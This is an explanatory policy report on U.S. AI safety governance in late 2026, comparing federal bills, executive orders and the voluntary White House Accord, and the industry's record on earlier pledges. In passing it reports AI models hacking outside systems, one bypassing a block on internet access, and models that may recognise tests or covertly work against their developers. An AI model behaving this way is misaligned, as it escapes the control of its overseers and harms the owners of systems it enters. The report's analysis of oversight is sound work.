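# AI safety in the United States: federal statute, executive action or industry commitments

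## The three ways Washington can act on AI safety

The U.S. federal government has three main ways to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Congress can pass a statute, which companies must obey. The president can issue an executive order, which directs federal agencies. The White House can also seek voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires companies to make. In early December 2026, the government was relying mainly on these commitments.

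### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety here covers only catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and AI agents that act outside their instructions. Catastrophic misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a model escapes the control of the company that built it or the person using it. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Copyright, biased hiring software and chatbots for children are also AI policy questions, but they involve other harms and mostly other laws.

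Lawmakers have drawn much the same boundary with the phrase "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025. Under that law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

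- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has nearly the same definition but adds cyber weapons. Both texts exclude lawful federal government activity, which presumably exempts lawful military use.

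An agent that disobeys its instructions will usually fall far short of the fifty-casualty threshold, so both texts have a broader term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to the government. The federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that broke into another firm's computers and hurt nobody would not qualify on that ground. Neither text defines "loss of control", so a good deal would depend on how regulators interpret it. The question has some urgency, since Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the AI safety failures behind that autumn's White House action as the most alarming series so far, and cited a newspaper report that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

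### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Both texts apply only to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They identify these models by the amount of computation used in training. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are small calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second without pause, would need nearly four months to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer.

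A safety law can use the number of operations needed to train a model as a stand-in for the model's capability, which is harder to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models that use more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. Developers can also estimate the figure before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. Under California's law, officials recommending changes to the definition must consider, among other things, whether developers can know this in advance and whether outsiders can check it.

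A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), and describes its central estimates as probably too low. Some of those models will be well behind the frontier of their day. Meanwhile, developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing through better data and new model designs, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute as a good first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but a poor measure of danger.

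The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, after a review at least every two years. The bill would not let the official lower it, so bringing smaller models in would take another act of Congress. California instead requires a state department to reassess the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to send recommendations to the legislature. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might later pose catastrophic risks and that it might then have to legislate again.

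A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and the heavier duties usually fall on larger developers. California sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill combines revenue with spending on AI development, so it would cover a company that spends billions before it earns much.

### Who makes the rules

Congress writes statutes by passing identical text in the House and the Senate, which the president then signs or vetoes. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. Introducing a bill is far easier than passing one. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

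Congress often leaves the details of a statute to a federal agency, which publishes a draft regulation, takes public comments and issues a final rule that companies must follow. The agency that comes closest to being responsible for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The president directs the agencies but cannot give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has provided. Courts settle disputes about the limits of those powers.

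States can legislate without Washington's permission because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. In the absence of federal action, California became what Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the "test bed" for governing frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, lists frontier safety statutes in New York and Illinois alongside California's as examples of the laws that the bill's clause on state law is meant to address.

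### Statutes, orders and promises

A federal statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can impose duties on companies, set penalties for breaching them and create agencies to enforce both.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Presidents have issued them since George Washington, though neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer for members of Congress. Within those powers it can carry the force of law, though many orders are more modest. For example, Basu reported that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and asked Congress to make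 the same change by statute. The second change needs Congress because an executive order cannot amend a statute.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no agency has the job of enforcing. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on the same day and which Trump called "morally binding". (The name reflects the new official vocabulary. The Accord concerns AI as it exists now.)

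The three instruments often contain the same measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on promises from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The state's law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain, but they can now be penalized for not following them.

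### Five tests for comparing them

Federal statutes, executive actions and industry commitments differ in whether they can bind a company, whether they can carry penalties for a breach, how fast Washington can make and change them, how hard they are to undo, and whether they can override state law.

Statutes are the strongest of the three at binding companies and punishing violations, provided Congress includes a penalty. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting and audit duties. An executive order binds agencies directly but companies only indirectly, through a statute that already gives the president authority over them or through the terms of government contracts. In 1992, for example, President George H. W. Bush used contract terms to make federal contractors tell employees that the law did not require them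 to join a union (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). A company that sold nothing to the government could have ignored that order. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House.

Executive action has the advantage of speed. Under a procedure dating from 1962, a draft order goes to the White House budget office, then to the Justice Department for a legal check, and then to the president for signature. Richards noted that a president faces no consequences for skipping these steps, and that some important orders have skipped them. An order can take effect when it is signed, but the work it requires takes longer. Agencies were still reporting on tasks under Biden's order nine months after he issued it. A signature also does not guarantee the result. Barack Obama ordered the first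 step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week as president, but the facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024.

Legislation is slower, though it can pass faster than its reputation suggests. California's law took under nine months from introduction to enactment. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on July 23, 2026 and went to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it became law, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would generally have a year before they had to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A bill signed in early 2027 would therefore place few of its main duties on companies before early 2028. Companies can announce commitments quickly, but the details can take longer. The six signatories of the Accord accepted four commitments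 without dates in September, and the dates followed about nine weeks later.

The ranking reverses for durability, with statutes first and voluntary commitments last. Repealing a statute takes a new statute, although a court can strike one down. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. In 1993 Bill Clinton reversed George H. W. Bush's order on notices to union workers; George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated. A company can drop a voluntary commitment without anyone's consent. Durability is a drawback, however, when the subject changes as quickly as AI does, because the obstacles that protect a good statute from a hostile administration also make its mistakes hard to correct. A compute threshold that only Congress can lower may well be one of those mistakes.

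The override test depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can displace state rules expressly, and courts can also infer that it meant to, for example when a company could not obey both sets of rules at once. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) sets out the usual arguments. Supporters of preemption want uniform national rules written by expert agencies, while opponents value state experiments and lawmakers who are closer to the voters. A federal regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. An executive order cannot create that power, and a company's promise has no effect on state law. A company that dislikes regulation therefore has a reason to want a federal statute, because nothing else can reliably free it from the growing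 number of state laws.

| Test | Federal statute | Executive order | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it bind a company? | Yes | Only through existing legal powers or government contracts | No |
| Can it punish a breach? | Yes, if Congress provides a penalty | Only with penalties or contract terms that already have a legal basis | No |
| How fast can Washington make and change it? | Months or years, plus time for regulations | Days or weeks, plus time for agencies to act | As soon as companies agree |
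| How hard is it to undo? | Hard: takes a new statute or a court ruling | Easy: a later president can revoke it | Very easy: a company can withdraw |
| Can it override state law? | Yes | Not by itself | No |

These answers are preliminary. The middle column is the least settled because it depends heavily on which older statutes a president can act under.

### The position in early December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI safety. The FRONTIER Act is one of several competing proposals. Another, drafted by Senate negotiators, would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California has already enacted its own law. The Accord fills part of the gap. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire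 outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (MPR News, 2026, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*), and the new Congress convenes in January. Trump remains president and can veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

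## What companies have promised the White House

The Accord is the third set of public safety promises that leading AI developers have made since 2023. They made the first to President Biden's White House. The second came out of an international summit in Seoul and was not made to the White House, but every company in the Accord had also joined it.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Five of the commitments bear on catastrophic misuse or loss of control:

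- Test models before release using both employees and outsiders, a practice known as red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The dangers to test for included help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself.
- Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
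- Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, from thieves and disloyal employees.
- Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
- Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through.

The other three dealt with labelling AI-generated sound and images, researching harms such as bias, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

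The commitments vary in precision. It is easy to check whether a company published a report on a new model, but few people can tell whether it "invested" enough in security. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and its contemporaries were exempt. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress never passed such a law, and the promises specify no other end date.

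### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would handle severe risks and set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It also had to explain how the company would notice that a model was approaching a threshold and what it would do then. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

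This is the strongest promise in any of the three sets because it is the only one that might require a company to give up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can word one so loosely that no test result would clearly cross it. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

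### The Accord, clause by clause

The Accord is much shorter than either predecessor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a two-page document, with the signatures on one page. Some accounts use its formal title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Under the Accord's central recommendation, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Some news reports made this sound like a requirement. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), for example, quoted much of the text but described the layers as mandates. The recommendation applies to the industry in general, but in the closing lines the signatories also made a promise for their own six companies. They wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this",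 whether or not any law requires it.

The first layer is internal controls. During both training and deployment, a company should monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, which roughly means how closely they pursue the aims their developer intended. The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to watch. A company should also make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that follows a run of incidents at three of the signatories earlier in 2026. Nearly everything else in the Accord describes a process rather than a result like this one, and a company can complete a process and still release a dangerous model.

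In the second layer, the company authorizes an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the problems it finds get fixed. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes the same check.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. An auditor could presumably say that the design was poor, but the Accord does not call for an opinion on that, or on whether the model is safe to release.

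The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. An independent director usually has no job at the company and no significant business ties to it. How much the committee adds will depend on who controls the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the shareholder votes and can in effect replace directors who displease him.

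Large American companies already have a similar system for their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, managers maintain controls over financial reporting, an outside auditor examines those controls at larger public companies, and a committee of independent directors hires and supervises the auditor. Financial auditors also work to common standards, investors can read their opinions, and an oversight board inspects the audit firms. The Accord copies the structure but omits these safeguards. Its four layers are supposed to give the public confidence in the technology, yet the auditors report to the company's board, and nothing obliges the company to publish what they find.

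The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, so common standards may come later. A startup called AIUC already released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Until the signatories adopt a standard, though, two auditors could use quite different methods to examine similar companies and both report no problems.

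Like the earlier promises, the Accord has no penalty and no enforcer. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The administration has since formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which meets with the companies about their progress. The 2023 companies had presented their promises as a bridge to regulation, but the 2026 signatories wrote only that turning their four layers into law or regulation "may make sense" eventually.

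### The December timetable

On December 3, after the companies met the task force, the White House published the dates that the September text had lacked. Stan set them out in full:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
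| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check that the company is complying |

The firmest deadlines are for the easiest tasks. A company can form a team and sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks. For the controls that would stop a model from breaking into somebody's computers, the company has promised only a plan by the end of December and minimum standards a month later. Those standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. The board meeting is only a target. The auditors have no finishing date, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before any outside assessment was complete.

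### Who signed and who did not

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some lists of signatories name SpaceX instead.

Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so a general dislike of such pledges cannot explain why they did not sign. Microsoft also accepted ten British-brokered principles for responsible AI development in December 2026, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The two companies' absence from the accord leaves a sizeable gap, because both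 build their own models and also rent other companies the computing power to run theirs.

No foreign developer signed the Accord either, although a few Chinese and European companies had joined the Seoul commitments.

### When a broken promise may be illegal

Breaking a promise to the president is not in itself illegal, but it may be if the promise misleads customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency responsible for consumer protection, enforces the ban. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

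The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including Facebook. In 2011 the agency alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private, then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that barred further misrepresentations. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

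An AI safety pledge could in principle lead to the same result. If a company told business customers that an independent auditor checked its models, won contracts partly on that basis, and never hired an auditor, that would look like an ordinary deception case. Most real cases would be harder.

Vague promises are harder to enforce. Courts tend to treat general boasts as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes literally, and a promise of "robust internal controls" comes close to that. "Hire an external auditor by December 31" is far easier to prove false, so the December timetable gave a regulator something definite to test as well as speeding the companies up. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers. That would be easier if a company had repeated it in its sales material than if it appeared only in the Accord, which Trump published on his social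 media site. A company that changed its mind could probably protect itself by withdrawing in public first, since customers who knew of the withdrawal could hardly claim that the old promise had misled them.

The remedies are also limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to win refunds for consumers, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, but state attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws.

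The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. In December 2025 it cancelled a year-old consent order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, and cited the administration's AI policy as a reason. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he did not include the FTC.

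Even an aggressive FTC could use deception law only to hold companies to what they had already said, and heavy enforcement might well lead their lawyers to promise less.

### The case for the Accord and the case against it

Speed is the easiest part of the defence to verify. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. A process that takes a week from idea to signature can respond to events faster than a legislature can. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a related reason for caution about statutes, saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI.

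The signatories also presented the Accord as a beginning. "This isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg told reporters, and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, called it "a start". Some in Trump's circle seemed more satisfied. David Sacks, one of the president's AI advisers, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. The Accord will be worth more if further steps follow, but Trump, who signed it, opposes federal legislation.

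Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and the companies do know their own systems better than any agency does. But Deutscher noted that the leading developers already had the kind of guardrails the Accord recommends, and that these did not always work. At OpenAI, a model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them design the controls, but a much weaker reason to let them choose who checks those controls and whether anyone else sees the results.

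The framework also had support from outside the industry. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics can object that Zuckerberg, whose own company the Accord covers, pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text, according to the reports that Stan collected. Each company will also choose its own auditor. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observed that the Accord does not name any auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has some reason to avoid a harsh finding, particularly when the developer can hire a more lenient firm the following year.

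Two weeks before the signing, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a shared standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The template for this body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. With a single testing body, developers would not have chosen their own examiners. The Accord keeps only one part of the idea, an agreement to meet regularly.

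Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the voluntary approach altogether. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers would reduce the risks. The Accord does little to change those dynamics. None of its four layers requires a company to delay a release, and a signatory that waited would have no assurance that Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese competitor would wait too.

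## How far voluntary promises have been kept

AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that required little of them and were easy to check, such as describing what a new model can do. Their record is worse on promises that are more demanding or that outsiders cannot check, and several companies have weakened the most demanding one, the promise to stop.

### Why a promise holds or fails

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of American chemical companies by King and Lenox, described three ways that companies can come to keep a promise without any penalty for breaking it. Other companies and the press can shame a firm that falls behind. Managers who work under a shared code may come to regard its standards as normal. And companies can learn from each other how to keep the promise more cheaply.

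The same features attract companies that do not intend to do the work. A poor performer can sign to look like everyone else, and a member that nobody inspects can adopt the code only on paper. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, added that the harm from one company's failure often falls on the whole industry, so each company has too little reason to prevent its own failures.

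Competition makes this worse when safety takes time. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have finished models of similar quality. Each can test its model for a month or release it at once. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, and the numbers are invented.

| | Birch tests | Birch releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 100, Birch 100 | Alder 60, Birch 120 |
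| **Alder releases at once** | Alder 120, Birch 60 | Alder 80, Birch 80 |

A company that releases alone gets a month's head start and takes customers from its rival. If both release at once, neither has a head start, and both lose money through accidents that testing would have prevented.

If Birch tests, Alder earns 100 by testing and 120 by releasing. If Birch releases, Alder earns 60 by testing and 80 by releasing. Whatever Birch does, Alder earns 20 more by releasing, and Birch is in the same position. Both therefore release and earn 80, although each would have earned 100 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, so both still release.

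A penalty can make testing the better choice. If a regulator fines any company that skips the test $30 million, releasing without testing earns only $90 million against a rival that tests and $50 million against one that does not, which is less than testing earns in either case. Any fine above $20 million would work if the regulator caught every offender, but if it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. Customers could have the same effect by taking more than $20 million of business away from a company that broke its word, provided they found out. The penalty must also cover both companies. If only Alder faces the fine, Alder tests and earns $60 million, while Birch releases without testing and earns $120 million.

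Companies can keep testing without the threat of a penalty if releasing first is worth less. Suppose some customers prefer to wait for a tested model, so a company that releases alone earns 90 and its rival, which is slower because it tests, earns 70. Alder now does best by testing if Birch tests (100 against 90) and by releasing if Birch releases (80 against 70). A promise is then useful, because each company wants to test as long as the other does. An inspector both companies trust might be enough to keep them testing.

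In reality there are more than two developers, and they face the same choice with every new model, which gives them some reason to keep their word. But the table includes only the companies' own profits. If the public bore most of the cost of an accident, both companies might be better off if neither tested.

### What companies disclosed about the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that accepted the Biden White House's commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores,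 and the full team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Nvidia scored 50%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they showed that they had red-teamed for every danger on the White House's list. The worst average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with 92%, but that figure overstates their performance because a company that made no such models passed automatically.

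A score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 text did not oblige companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators based on public documents alone, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

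A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise, because some commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also hard to know what the promises changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, and the researchers suggested requiring companies that sign future commitments to report what they have done,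 perhaps six months after signing.

### Safety frameworks and the AI Safety Index

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline. The latest count is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index scores only nine leading developers. Five of them had published a framework by June 3, 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

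Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had made the same promise in Seoul. Neither had published a full framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they had not made that promise.

The Seoul promise is only one reason the other five companies have frameworks. California's law also requires one, and the Future of Life Institute noted that companies were updating theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

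Seven outside experts graded the companies for the index in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very advanced systems under control, no company scored above D+.

More importantly, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The retreat fits the first version of the two-company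 example, in which the company that waits alone does worst. Companies may still pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training twice later in the year.

The letter grades deserve some caution, because the institute chose the panel and the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. Companies also earn marks for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with that policy. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

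### What public documents leave out

Researchers who score public documents can tell whether a framework exists, whether it was published on time and whether its wording has changed, but not whether employees follow it or whether the safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful. It did not try to grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose that spending.

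An accurate disclosure can still omit what readers most need to know. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, which the nonprofit evaluator METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Anyone scoring the public report would have given Anthropic credit for publishing an estimate, but could not have seen how close it was to two.

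### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The strongest recent voluntary step is meant to close this gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this can be too late, because a model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. In addition, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the argument, but tests of a finished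 model cannot catch something that happened months earlier.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

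In November METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

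OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors, each with a defined task:

- Apollo Research is placing six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)
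- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The published terms differ on what the public will be able to read:

| Arrangement | What may stay out of the public report | What the evaluator may still say |
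|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, including evidence for a conclusion | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; anything learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions, or a refusal to confirm something, limit its conclusions |
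| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, though a company could often find another reason to request one.

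The limit on internal models is more serious, because risks from internal use were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside the companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but the public will learn only about released models. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought it might well satisfy the Accord, but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge.

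### How independent the evaluators are

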